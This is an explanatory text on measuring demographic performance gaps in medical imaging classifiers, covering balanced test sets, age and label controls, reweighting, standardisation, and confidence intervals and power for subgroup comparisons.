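Under covariate shift, people with the same inputs get the same score and have the same chance of having the label, whatever their group, so only differences in the mix of inputs can produce a gap. Under label shift, a model that sees only the inputs gives ill people the same distribution of scores in every group, and likewise for healthy people, so only differences in prevalence can produce a gap. Both arguments hold for any model, even a badly fitted one, so a model isn't shown to be good when its gap disappears. "None of the three"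 means that no single control is guaranteed to remove the gap, though one may happen to.

Controlling for the score means comparing people who received the same score from the model. If each score corresponds to the same chance of disease in every group, such as 30% for a score of 0.3, the groups can differ in performance only because they contain different mixes of low-risk and high-risk people. In practice, this means checking the model's calibration in each group.

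Once the model receives group membership, controlling for the label is no longer enough under label shift. The settings of one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations make it possible to calculate the effect. Half of one group is ill and a tenth of the other. There is a single input, which varies around 1 in ill people and −1 in healthy people in both groups. The model flags everyone whose probability of illness is at least 50%. For ideal models, the calculation gives:

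| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without group membership, 50% ill | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Without group membership, 10% ill | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| With group membership, 50% ill | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| With group membership, 10% ill | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

A model that uses group membership as an input flags people more readily in the group where illness is common and less readily in the group where it is rare. It is more accurate in both groups than a model without that input, but the gap in true positive rate (TPR) grows from 0 to 0.38. Making prevalence equal in the test set would not change this gap.

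This matters for X-rays even if the model isn't given the patient's race. Glocker and colleagues note that neural networks can recognise race from the image, so an X-ray model could behave to some extent as if race were an input.

### Simulations and two census tasks

Pfohl and colleagues tested the table with simulations. For each setting, they simulated 70,000 people, trained models on 50,000 of them and evaluated the models on the rest. To test a control, they weighted the whole test population so that its distribution of that control matched a given group's, then subtracted the weighted population's performance from the group's own. A result near zero means the control accounts for the difference.

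The results largely matched the theory. For models that didn't receive group membership, controlling for the inputs removed the difference in prediction error only under covariate shift, or when the groups' inputs overlapped so little that group membership could be inferred from them. In every other setting, adding group membership improved predictions, though often sensitivity rose while specificity fell, or the reverse. Controlling for the label worked only under label shift, and only if the model didn't receive group membership.

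The simulations mainly confirm that the algebra still holds with fitted models and finite samples. They use a single input, and some of the shifts are extreme. Under presentation shift, for example, ill people have higher input values than healthy people in one group and lower values in the other.

The researchers also used real census records from California, covering 2013 to 2018, with six racial and ethnic groups. The first task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, from inputs such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours. It covered about 950,000 people, and the share earning more than $50,000 ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among White people. The second task was to predict whether someone aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. It covered about 730,000 people, and the share with public insurance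 ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

In the income task, giving the model people's race or ethnicity improved its predictions only slightly, and the inputs accounted for much of the performance gap between groups. This is roughly what covariate shift would produce. In the insurance task, the same information improved predictions for nearly every group, and the inputs generally did not account for the gaps, so something else that affects insurance must vary between groups. Nobody knows the true causal diagram for either task, but the tests can still provide evidence against a proposed one.

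### Holding label and age constant together

For medical images, controlling for only the label or only the inputs usually doesn't work. Age affects both how an X-ray looks and how likely the patient is to be ill, so matching on the label alone leaves a difference in age between the groups. Matching on the whole image is hardly possible, and would also hold constant the signs of disease that the model has to find. A natural choice is to control for both the label and age. The following derivation extends Pfohl and colleagues' reasoning to that case, which their table doesn't include.

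Let R be the model's score and G the patient's age band. Suppose that among people with the same label in the same age band, scores have the same distribution in every group:

P(R | Y, G, A) = P(R | Y, G)

Now give every group the same joint distribution of label and age, Q(Y, G). In the resulting test set, the joint distribution of scores and labels in group a is

P(R, Y | A = a) = Σ P(R | Y, G, A = a) × Q(Y, G) = Σ P(R | Y, G) × Q(Y, G)

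where the sum runs over the age bands. The last expression doesn't contain a, so it is the same for every group. TPR, FPR, PPV, AUC and any other measure based on scores and labels must then be equal, apart from chance. In the earlier example where the FPR for "no finding" was 0.30 among young patients and 0.15 among old ones, making 40% of the patients with an abnormality young in both groups gives an FPR of 0.21 in both.

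The condition is less strict than label shift because it concerns only the scores, not the whole image. X-rays may show a patient's race without affecting the result, provided the model's score doesn't depend on the features that reveal it. If the model gives higher scores to everyone in the group where disease is more common, the condition fails and the gap the evaluator hopes to detect remains.

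The condition can also fail for reasons unrelated to how the model treats race. Among patients of the same age, severity may differ between groups, for instance because doctors diagnose one group later. Wide age bands can also leave a difference in age, since patients aged 40 to 59 might average 45 in one group and 55 in another.

Other illnesses affect the FPR. A model is probably less likely to falsely detect pleural effusion on a normal scan than on one that shows pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Glocker and colleagues' counts for the Boston sample imply that 46% of Black patients' scans without effusion were labelled "no finding", compared with 40% of White patients'. Age explains part of this difference, but any difference that remains within age bands could give Black patients a lower FPR for effusion.

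The equipment and the patient's position matter too. Hospitals often take X-rays from front to back with a portable machine when a patient is too ill to stand, and from back to front otherwise. If one group has more of the portable-machine images, its scores may differ from other groups' scores even among patients of the same age and with the same label.

Labelling errors are the hardest of these problems to fix. If doctors miss disease more often in one group, more of that group's patients labelled "no finding" will actually have the disease. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that a model that recognised disease in those patients would appear to make extra errors, while a model that learned to copy the doctors' mistakes might show no gap. They consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

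Lotfinia and colleagues compared false positive rates (FPRs) between racial groups within each hospital, and then among images that also shared an X-ray view and age band. Since FPR covers only images without the label, the second comparison holds label, age band, view and hospital constant. The average racial difference was still statistically significant in 88 of the 117 models. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model flagged 28% of White patients' images without the finding and 13% of Hispanic patients'. It also found 70% of the cases among the White patients and 50% among the Hispanic patients. For most of these models, scores differ by race even among patients in the same age band and with the same label. The comparison doesn't show whether severity, other illnesses, labelling or the model itself is responsible.

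### Confounders, disadvantage and selection

A characteristic may differ between groups and affect performance without being something the evaluator should hold constant. Its place in the causal diagram matters.

Age is a confounder when researchers compare patients by health insurance, because age influences which insurance people have, not the other way round. Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, patients aged 60 or more supplied 81% of the X-rays from people with Medicare, against 28% for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Within hospitals, the median FPR difference between insurance groups was 0.089, when chance alone would have produced 0.020. Within age bands, it was 0.063, when chance alone would have produced 0.054. Most of the apparent effect of insurance was therefore an effect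 of age, and holding age constant made the comparison more informative.

Severity can differ from other characteristics because it may be one way that disadvantage affects patients. *No Fair Lunch* describes hospitals in different places whose referral policies send patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. Holding the stage constant shows whether the model reads equally advanced disease equally well, but it also removes the effects of late referral from the comparison. Advanced disease is often easier to see, so the group with worse access to care could have the higher TPR and look well served in the unadjusted figures. Reporting results both with and without severity as a control lets readers see how the model performs on equally advanced disease and how late referral changes the comparison.

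As a rough test for such cases, *No Fair Lunch* suggests imagining the model in a setting without bias and asking whether the difference between the groups would remain. Late referral would disappear, but old people would still have a greater risk of Alzheimer's disease. A model that reads brain scans should therefore use signs of age, even when age is held constant to compare racial groups. Palmer (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, similarly warns that forcing a model to ignore age can suppress information useful for diagnosis.

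The test doesn't always give a clear answer. One group's patients may be younger because the hospital serves a young neighbourhood, or because poor living conditions make people ill earlier in life. Age is simply a confounder in the first case, but it is partly a result of disadvantage in the second. In a 2023 workshop version of their paper, *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models*, Pfohl and colleagues stressed that choosing controls requires knowledge of the field and that unsuitable controls can produce misleading results.

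Selection into the data can distort a characteristic before the evaluator sees it. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, 80% of healthy people enter the data in both groups, but only 50% of ill people do in the first group and 25% in the second. If 20% of each group were ill, prevalence in the data would be 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. An ideal model fitted to these data, with group membership as an input, would score a person with a true risk of 50% at 0.38 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. TPR and FPR would remain accurate for each group, because the ill people who enter are still typical of the ill people in their group.

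The patients in a test set are often not typical of their demographic group. Castro and colleagues note that doctors refer a mole for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy results lacks the cancers that looked harmless. Suppose doctors are slower to become suspicious of moles on dark skin. The dark-skinned patients in the data would then have mostly obvious cancers, and a model's TPR for them would look better than it is. Balancing the groups by age and diagnosis wouldn't correct this, because the patients with less obvious cancers are missing from the data.

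## Building a balanced test set

A balanced test set gives every subgroup the same joint distribution of label and age, or of whatever other variables the evaluator chooses to hold constant. Hospital data are rarely balanced in this way, so evaluators usually start from an ordinary test set, repeat some images and leave out others. They run the same model once on every image, save the scores, and then change only how much each image counts.

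### The procedure

1. Choose the target distribution, which is the share of images that every group will have in each combination of age band and label.
2. Define strata by race, age band and label jointly. Three racial groups, four age bands and two label values make 24 strata.
3. Count the images in each stratum. If the target calls for images from an empty stratum, widen the age bands, leave that band out for every group, or find more images.
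4. Draw images at random from each stratum until their number reaches the target count. Draw with replacement, which means that an image goes back into the pool and can come up again.
5. Verify the result by comparing the groups' ages among images with the label, and then among images without it.
6. Apply the same decision threshold as before balancing, to every group.
7. Score the original and balanced sets and report the results side by side.

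The invented counts below are for pleural effusion. The target is Group A's own mix, scaled to 1,000 images per group.

| | Group A, original | Group B, original | Target for each group | Average draws per Group B image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, 60 or over | 900 | 60 | 300 | 5.0 |
| Effusion, under 60 | 300 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| No effusion, 60 or over | 900 | 150 | 300 | 2.0 |
| No effusion, under 60 | 900 | 250 | 300 | 1.2 |

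In the original data, 40% of Group A's images and 20% of Group B's show effusion, and Group B's patients are younger. In the balanced set, both groups have 40% prevalence and the same ages within each label. Suppose the model flags 54 of Group B's 60 older effusions and 28 of its 40 younger ones. Its TPR for Group B is 0.82 in the original set. In the balanced set, three quarters of the effusions come from older patients, so the expected TPR is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.70, or 0.85. The 300 older effusions in the balanced set are repeats of only 60 images, so they carry much less information than 300 different images would.

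Joint strata are necessary because matching on age and then separately on prevalence can leave a gap unchanged, as it did for the age-only model described earlier. Narrow age bands match ages more closely but contain fewer images each. Wide bands are easier to fill, but one group may be older than another within a band, which the check in step 5 should reveal.

A test set with equal effusion prevalence across groups may still have unequal pneumothorax prevalence, so each label generally needs its own balanced set. Labels that never occur together can share one. For example, an evaluator could sort images into "no finding", "effusion" and "other", and balance all three shares at once. This would also equalise the share of healthy patients among the images without effusion, which matters because other illnesses can affect the FPR for effusion.

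For step 5, a single number can supplement the plots. Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, used the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare patients in an image collection with the US population. For two distributions S and T with average M = (S + T)/2, it is

JSD = √( ½ Σ S log₂(S/M) + ½ Σ T log₂(T/M) )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 20% of one group and 60% of another are young, the distance between their age mixes is 0.35. Whitney and colleagues summed only over categories in which both distributions had patients. That calculation can miss a stratum that is empty in one group, so the count in step 3 is still necessary.

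If the evaluator picks a new threshold on the balanced set, a group's FPR may change because its mix of patients changed, because the threshold moved, or both. Keeping the threshold fixed rules out the second cause. The groups then don't need to contribute equal numbers of images, since the evaluator calculates each group's TPR and FPR from that group alone.

### How Glocker and colleagues did it

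Glocker and colleagues resampled two test sets, one of 38,240 scans from CheXpert and one of 55,262 from MIMIC-CXR. They drew scans with replacement to give the racial groups equal weight, while controlling for age differences and disease prevalence in each group. They reported AUC, TPR, FPR and Youden's J for both the original and balanced sets. In the balanced sets, the performance gaps largely closed for "no finding", but some remained for pleural effusion.

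The paper doesn't specify how age was matched, or whether it was matched within each label, so age may still have contributed to the gaps that remained. An earlier preprint, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, has a supplement that plots the balanced sets' age distributions and numbers of scans, both by race and disease. Those are the right plots for checking a joint match. The preprint also states that the resampling scripts are in the team's public code repository.

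Glocker and colleagues chose the threshold to give an FPR of 0.20 over the "whole patient population", but it is also unclear whether this means the original test set or the balanced one. It is probably the balanced one, because the average of the three racial groups' FPRs is 0.20 on the balanced sets for both labels at both hospitals, while on the original sets it varies between 0.19 and 0.21. If they set a new threshold for each test set, comparisons between groups within a balanced set are still fair, because all groups share the threshold. But the change in a single group's FPR from the original set to the balanced set partly reflects the new threshold.

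In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022), Glocker, Jones and colleagues used the same method to test a foundation model, a large pretrained model that supplies image features for other models to build on. They again corrected for race, age and prevalence, this time for four labels: "no finding", pleural effusion, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pneumothorax. They don't state in the methods section whether they built a separate balanced set for each label. Some patients have many scans, which complicates sampling by scan, so they repeated their analysis of the model's features with one scan per patient. Their conclusions stayed the same.

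### Choosing the target

Two evaluators can follow the procedure correctly and report different gaps because they chose different targets. Suppose the FPR for "no finding" is 0.30 for young patients and 0.15 for old patients in Group A, and 0.34 and 0.15 in Group B. Young patients make up 20% of the patients with an abnormality in Group A and 60% in Group B.

| Age mix | FPR, Group A | FPR, Group B | Gap in percentage points |
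|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own | 0.180 | 0.264 | 8.4 |
| Group A's (20% young) | 0.180 | 0.188 | 0.8 |
| Even (50% young) | 0.225 | 0.245 | 2.0 |
| Group B's (60% young) | 0.240 | 0.264 | 2.4 |

The model performs equally well on old patients in both groups but misses four more young patients per hundred in Group B. The balanced gap is therefore four points multiplied by the share of young patients in the target mix. All three balanced figures are correct, but they measure different things. Using Group B's mix gives the effect on Group B's actual patients. For every 1,000 with an abnormality, the model misses 24 more than it would if it performed as well on them as on Group A's patients of the same age. Using Group A's mix gives the gap that would appear if Group B had the same age mix as Group A. An even mix describes neither group, but it's a reasonable convention for comparing several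 models or hospitals.

For a hospital deciding whether to use a model, the natural target is the mix of all the patients it expects to examine. If the two groups supply equal numbers of patients with an abnormality, 40% of those patients are young and the gap is 1.6 points.

The choice of target mix can even determine which group looks worse. Suppose Group B's FPR for old patients were 0.13 instead of 0.15, so that the model did worse on Group B's young patients than on Group A's, but better on its old patients. Group B's overall FPR would then be 0.8 percentage points lower than Group A's if the target were Group A's mix, and 1.6 points higher if it were Group B's. No single figure describes this pattern well, so the evaluator should publish the rates for each stratum next to the balanced result. As with the controls, the evaluator should choose the target before seeing any error rates.

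Some evaluators take the target from an outside source, such as a census or a disease register. This makes sense when the model will serve a whole country, but the outside source may be incomplete. Whitney and colleagues compared image data with COVID-19 case counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Race was missing for over 30% of the CDC's cases and ethnicity for over 40%.

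### Splitting a gap into parts

The same figures allow an evaluator to divide the raw gap into a composition part, which comes from the groups' different age mixes, and a remainder, which comes from different error rates at the same age. One way to write the split is

FPR of B − FPR of A = Σ (share of B in stratum s − share of A in s) × FPR of A in s + Σ share of B in s × (FPR of B in s − FPR of A in s)

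The shares here cover only patients without the label. The first sum is the part of the gap due to composition. Giving Group A the same age mix as Group B raises Group A's FPR from 0.180 to 0.240, or 6.0 points. The second sum is the remaining 2.4 points, which is the balanced gap when both groups have Group B's age mix.

Using Group A's mix for the remainder gives 7.6 points for composition and 0.8 for the remainder. An even mix gives 6.4 and 2.0. Composition accounts for between 71% and 90% of the raw gap, depending on the target mix. Demographers and economists have long used this kind of split, which they call Kitagawa decomposition and Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, and they face the same choice of target mix. A common compromise is to average the two groups' mixes, which here gives 6.8 points for composition and 1.6 for the remainder.

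Percentages of the gap are misleading when the two parts have opposite signs. In an earlier example, Group C had the same age mix as Group B here but lower FPRs than Group A at every age, and its overall FPR was 2.4 points below Group A's. With Group C's mix as the target, composition adds 6.0 points and the remainder subtracts 8.4, so composition would "explain" −250% of the gap. Reporting both parts in percentage points avoids this.

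The remainder includes everything that differs between the groups within a stratum, such as severity, other illnesses and labelling errors, so it isn't yet a measure of bias in the model. The formula doesn't work for AUC, which isn't an average over strata, but an evaluator can still report the raw AUC gap, the balanced gap and the difference between them.

### One-to-one matching

An evaluator can match individual patients instead of filling strata, looking for a patient in the larger group to pair with each patient in the smaller one. The two should have the same label, sex and type of X-ray, and be within a year or two of each other in age. Each image then appears only once, and the match can be closer than broad age bands allow. This works well when one group is much larger than the other, because most patients in the smaller group will have a close match.

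Matching discards data. The CheXpert test set that Glocker and colleagues used has 2,746 scans from Black patients and 29,844 from White patients. Matching one White patient's scan to each Black patient's scan would leave out 91% of the White patients' scans. Matching also makes the mix of the smaller group's matched members the target, usually without anyone discussing it. If the oldest patients in that group have no match, the result no longer covers them. With three or more groups, finding sets of similar patients becomes harder, and resampling or weighting is usually more practical.

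### Weighting

Drawing an image five times on average has the same expected effect as counting it once with a weight of five. The draws per image in the first table can therefore serve as weights, which give the result that resampling would approach as the number of draws grows, without the random variation. Resampling is convenient when the plotting and scoring software accepts only a plain list of images.

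In the simulations described earlier, Pfohl and colleagues weighted the whole test population to resemble one group at a time. If V stands for the characteristics to hold constant, the weight of each case for group a is

w ∝ P(A = a | V)

A case therefore gets more weight if people with its characteristics often belong to group a. The test statistic, T, is group a's performance minus the weighted population's performance.

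These weights can't become extreme, because a probability never exceeds 1. But the population includes the group itself, which makes T smaller than the direct gap between two groups. Suppose Groups A and B from the worked example each have 1,000 patients with an abnormality. Three quarters of the young patients are in Group B, so the young patients' FPR in the combined population is 0.33, close to Group B's own 0.34. T for Group B is then 0.6 points, while the direct gap with the same age mix is 2.4 points. T is therefore more useful for testing whether a gap remains than for judging its size.

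Pfohl and colleagues also describe weights for other comparisons. Weighting group a's cases by 1/P(A = a | V) gives the group the population's mix, and weighting them by P(A = a′ | V) / P(A = a | V) gives it the mix of another group, a′. Both weights can make results unstable because the denominator is tiny where group a is rare. With the second weight, if a stratum holds 10% of group a′ but only 0.1% of group a, each of group a's cases there counts 100 times as much as a case from a stratum with equal shares.

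A method by Cai and colleagues (2023), which Pfohl and colleagues also tried, avoids this by using a target that concentrates on the range both groups cover:

Q(V) ∝ P(V | a) × P(V | a′) / (P(V | a) + P(V | a′))

The weight for a case in group a is then proportional to P(V | a′) / (P(V | a) + P(V | a′)), and the weight for a case in group a′ has P(V | a) as the numerator instead. In the stratum just described, a case from group a would count about twice as much as one from a stratum with equal shares, rather than 100 times as much. A stratum that is empty in either group gets no weight. For the worked example, the target is 36% young and the gap is 1.4 points. This method suits groups that overlap poorly, but the target describes no actual population, and patients outside the shared range drop out of the comparison, even if the model performs worst on them.

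The evaluator can calculate all these probabilities by counting if there are only a few strata, but most strata would be nearly empty with many characteristics or with exact age. Pfohl and colleagues instead trained a model to predict group membership from V and used its predictions. Being able to use predictions this way is the main advantage of weighting over strata. The balance then depends on how good the predictions are, so it is still essential to check the weighted age distributions.

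### Direct standardisation

Epidemiologists usually calculate each stratum's rate first and then average the rates, using the target's shares as weights. The table of age mixes above uses this method, called standardisation. For TPR and FPR, it gives the same result as stratum weights, but it needs only the rates, not the images or scores, so a reader can apply a new target to a published table.

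In *Apples-to-apples*, Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues (2025) compared how often labels occur in CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They divided both collections by sex and five age bands, then reweighted CheXpert to match the NIH collection. All five labels they studied were more common in CheXpert.

| | Crude gap (points) | Gap after standardising (points) | Reduction |
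|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 1.96 | 1.47 | 25% |
| Atelectasis | 4.85 | 2.84 | 41% |
| Pleural effusion | 28.10 | 19.03 | 32% |
| Edema | 21.70 | 14.78 | 32% |
| Cardiomegaly | 9.45 | 6.55 | 31% |

Age and sex thus account for about 25% to 40% of the differences in prevalence. The study compares label frequencies between whole datasets, rather than a model's errors between demographic groups. It shows that age and sex can matter a good deal in real chest X-ray data but still leave most of a difference unexplained. The remaining 19-point difference in pleural effusion probably reflects sicker patients at Stanford, different labelling software, or both. Badawy and colleagues matched CheXpert to the NIH collection's mix of age and sex, and matching the NIH collection to CheXpert instead could have produced different percentages.

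### Stratified sampling at collection

Organisations that collect images can plan the make-up of a test set in advance, which reduces the need to repeat images later. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collection that began with COVID-19 images, releases about 80% of its patients' data to the public and keeps about 20% hidden for testing. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how it divides them. If a patient is already in the collection, MIDRC puts their new images in the same set as their earlier ones. It sorts new patients into strata by hospital, type of image, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, and splits each stratum at random, 80 to 20.

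Baughan and colleagues tested this on 5,000 patients, stratifying by every characteristic except hospital. The remaining six produced 9,072 possible strata, more than the number of patients. Over 2,000 repetitions, stratifying still matched the two sides more closely than a simple random split did for most categories. The exceptions were very rare categories, such as American Indian or Alaska Native, which had only 17 patients. Stratifying can't help when a stratum contains one patient, because that patient has a 20% chance of going to the hidden side with either method.

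This procedure makes the hidden data resemble the public data, but it doesn't make the racial groups resemble each other. If the Black patients who enter the collection are younger than the White patients, they will be younger in both the public and the hidden data. To make the groups comparable, an evaluator would have to sample each one towards the same target.

MIDRC has also sampled a test set to match national figures. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to score the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The organisers wanted the test patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity to match the CDC's figures for COVID-19 cases, and they came within 5%. Three radiologists had scored each of 1,267 X-rays, and the organisers then had to drop 256 of them to reach the desired mix. Sampling before the scoring couldn't have prevented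 all of this loss, because the organisers also wanted the validation and test sets to have the same distribution of severity, which they knew only after the scoring. As with the 80 to 20 split, matching the whole test set to national figures doesn't give each racial group the same distribution of age or severity.

### Synthetic images for sparse strata

None of these methods can add patients who are missing from the data. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested whether artificial images could substitute for them. They adapted Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general image generator, to produce slices of chest CT scans from a short text giving age, sex and whether the patient has COVID-19. They then measured how well five classifiers, all trained on real scans, detected COVID-19 in each combination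 of sex and age band.

Ibrahim and colleagues used a large real test set of 71,037 slices from 746 patients as the reference. They compared it with a small real test set of 16,761 slices from 187 patients and a synthetic set with the same size and mix as the reference. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises the four-cell table of counts in one number and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The table shows how far each test set's estimates were from the reference on average.

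| Slices per sex and age cell in the small real set | Error of the small real set | Error of the synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

The synthetic images gave better estimates in sparse cells and worse ones in well-filled cells. At the small set's average of 90 slices per patient, 1,500 slices would come from only about 17 patients. Estimates from the synthetic set ranked the seven subgroups that could be compared in the same order as the reference, while the small real set's ranking matched the reference less closely (a rank correlation of 0.61).

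Ibrahim and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on real data and using the same threshold for the synthetic images. With a threshold chosen on real validation scans, the coefficient was 0.026 lower on synthetic images than on real ones. Tuning the threshold on the synthetic images would have reduced this difference to 0.017, hiding part of the error caused by replacing real images with synthetic ones.

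The results come from one generator and one dataset, and the strata didn't include race. The generator also followed the requested age poorly: a separate classifier recognised the intended age band in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic images, where chance would give 20%. An image made for an empty stratum of patients over 80 may therefore not look like a scan of someone over 80. The test was also easier than a real shortage would be, because Ibrahim and colleagues drew both real test sets from a pool of 87,798 slices and had trained the generator on 62,829 of them. An evaluator with an empty stratum has no such images to train on, so the generator would have to extrapolate how the disease looks in those patients from how it looks in others. For now, synthetic images are less suited to completing a balanced test set than to showing which sparse strata deserve more real scans.

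## How much certainty is left after balancing

Balancing usually makes a group's error rates less precise. If an evaluator draws the same image five times, the model gives it the same score each time, so the repeats give that image more influence without adding information about how the model would perform on other patients. The result then depends more on whether a few heavily used images happened to be easy or hard.

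### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision as the weighted ones. If w is the weight of a case, or the number of times the evaluator draws it, then

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Suppose a group has 100 cases, 60 young and 40 old, and the target is 20% young. Each young case gets a weight of 20/60, or 1/3, and each old case a weight of 80/40, or 2. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to about 167, so the effective sample size is 10,000/167, or 60. Confidence intervals become about 1.3 times as wide. With equal weights, the effective sample size equals the number of cases, which is its maximum.

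TPR is calculated only from images with the label. In the worked example of the balancing procedure, Group B's 100 images with effusion became 400 draws, which estimate TPR about as precisely as 91 separate images would. An evaluator who treated the draws as 400 separate images would report a TPR of 0.85 with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.88. The correct interval, calculated from the two age bands, is about 0.78 to 0.92.

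The loss can be large. In *The impact of self-report inaccuracy in the UK Biobank*, weights that made participants in a British health study more representative reduced an actual sample of 63,896 to an effective one of 24,437, a loss of 62%. Capping the largest weights limits the loss, but the groups then no longer match the target. In *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, Remiro-Azócar (2022) simulated weighted comparisons of drug trials whose patient populations overlapped poorly, and found that capping improved precision substantially but introduced considerable bias.

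### A published interval that is too narrow

Glocker and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for both their original and their resampled test sets. These are the TPRs for "no finding" in CheXpert:

| | Scans with the label, original set | TPR, original set | TPR, resampled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,509 | 0.79 (0.77–0.80) | 0.80 (0.78–0.81) |
| Asian | 495 | 0.80 (0.76–0.83) | 0.79 (0.78–0.81) |
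| Black | 312 | 0.84 (0.80–0.88) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |

For a rate p measured on n independent scans, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side. With a rate of 0.84 and 312 scans, this margin is 0.04, which matches the published interval for Black patients in the original set. With a rate of 0.81 and the same 312 scans, the margin is also about 0.04, so the interval should run from 0.77 to 0.85 at its narrowest. The published interval runs from 0.80 to 0.82. A margin of 0.01 would require about 5,900 distinct scans. Even if the published interval was rounded from 0.795 to 0.825, it would require about 2,600.

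The most likely explanation is that the calculation counted repeated scans as new ones. Glocker and colleagues used bootstrapping, which redraws the data many times with replacement and measures how much the result varies. They don't state whether they redrew from the original scans or from the resampled set, so this explanation is an inference from the published numbers. If they used the resampled set, and each of the 312 scans appeared in it at least eight times on average, the result would vary as little as if the hospital had supplied thousands of different scans. The other rows of the table fit this explanation. The smaller groups have wider intervals in the original set, but all three racial groups have similarly narrow intervals in the resampled set, where they have equal weight.

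The problem affects the intervals, not the rates. Black patients' balanced FPR for "no finding" is 0.20, the same as White patients', with a published interval of 0.19 to 0.20. With 2,434 scans, that interval should be no narrower than 0.18 to 0.22, so the gap of zero has a margin of error of at least 1.7 percentage points either way. For pleural effusion, the balanced TPR is 0.72 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients. With 897 positive scans from Black patients, that six-point gap has a margin of error of about three points, and its interval would still exclude zero if the effective number of scans were half as large. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the effusion gap, but the evidence that no gap remains for "no finding" is weaker than the published intervals suggest.

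### Bootstrapping patients from the original data

Several scans of one person also carry less information than the same number of scans from different people, because a model that misreads one is likely to misread the next. The 2,746 CheXpert test scans from Black patients come from 879 people, about three each. If n scans include m from each patient, and the correlation between the model's errors on a patient's scans is ρ, the effective sample size is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the 2,746 scans would carry about as much information as 1,300 scans from different people.

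The same problem occurs with hospital stays. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of true positive rates by race uses 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other, from only 38 and 24 patients. Glocker and colleagues ran a check on their foundation model with one scan per patient, but did not extend it to the intervals for the model's error rates.

A bootstrap that accounts for both the weights and the repeated scans works as follows:

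1. Draw patients with replacement from the original test set, separately within each racial group, and keep all the scans of each patient drawn.
2. Recount the strata and recalculate the weights that bring each group to the target distribution.
3. Calculate each group's error rate at the fixed threshold, and then the gap between the groups.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval.

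Step 2 uses weights rather than random draws to avoid adding random variation. If a stratum is often empty in these rounds, the evaluator should merge it with another and start again.

Pfohl and colleagues bootstrapped their original test data 10,000 times, which avoids counting repeats as new cases. But they calculated the weights once and kept them fixed. Remiro-Azócar recommends recalculating them in every round, because the weights are estimates and would differ in another sample.

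The confidence interval for the gap matters more than the groups' separate intervals. If one group's FPR is 0.20 and another's is 0.23, each with a margin of 0.02, the two intervals overlap. But the gap of 0.03 has a margin of about 0.028, so its interval excludes zero.

Bootstrapping is unreliable in very small groups. If a model finds all nine of a group's positive cases, every round gives a TPR of 1.00 and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, gives 0.70 to 1.00. Even a valid interval may be too wide to be useful. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of methods for correcting unfair early warning systems, includes a group of 42 people of unknown gender. Their TPR was 0.67, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.88. The published rates imply 12 correct flags among 18 positives. One correction method raised the TPR to 0.72, which amounts to one more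 correct flag.

### How many cases a three-point gap requires

In the original CheXpert test set, the FPR for "no finding" was 0.20 for White patients and 0.23 for Black patients. Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size. To have 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

scans without the label. The number depends mostly on the size of the gap. To distinguish 0.20 from 0.30 takes about 290 scans per group, and to distinguish it from 0.21 takes about 25,600.

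When one group is small, a very large comparison group partly makes up for it. CheXpert's 2,434 scans from Black patients and 27,335 from White patients would give about 92% power to detect the three-point gap if all the scans were independent and equally weighted. If weighting and repeated scans halved both effective sample sizes, power would fall to about 67%, and the test would miss a real gap of this size about one time in three.

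*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) examines how extreme the decisions in a small group must be before they count as evidence of bias. It applies this to the share of people who receive an unfavourable decision, but the idea also works for FPR. If the FPR is 0.20 overall, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 5 false positives among 10 patients without the label, or 28 among 100.

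The choice of statistical test also matters. *FairTree* (2026) compares two tests for a difference in prediction error between two simulated groups with 500 cases in total. One kept high power when the smaller group supplied only 20% of the cases, while the other had low power regardless of the split.

### Many groups and many labels

Comparing three racial groups in pairs, on both TPR and FPR, for each of 14 labels takes 84 tests. Even if no real gap exists, on average about four of them will be significant at the 5% level. Adding age bands, sexes and insurance types brings the number of tests into the hundreds.

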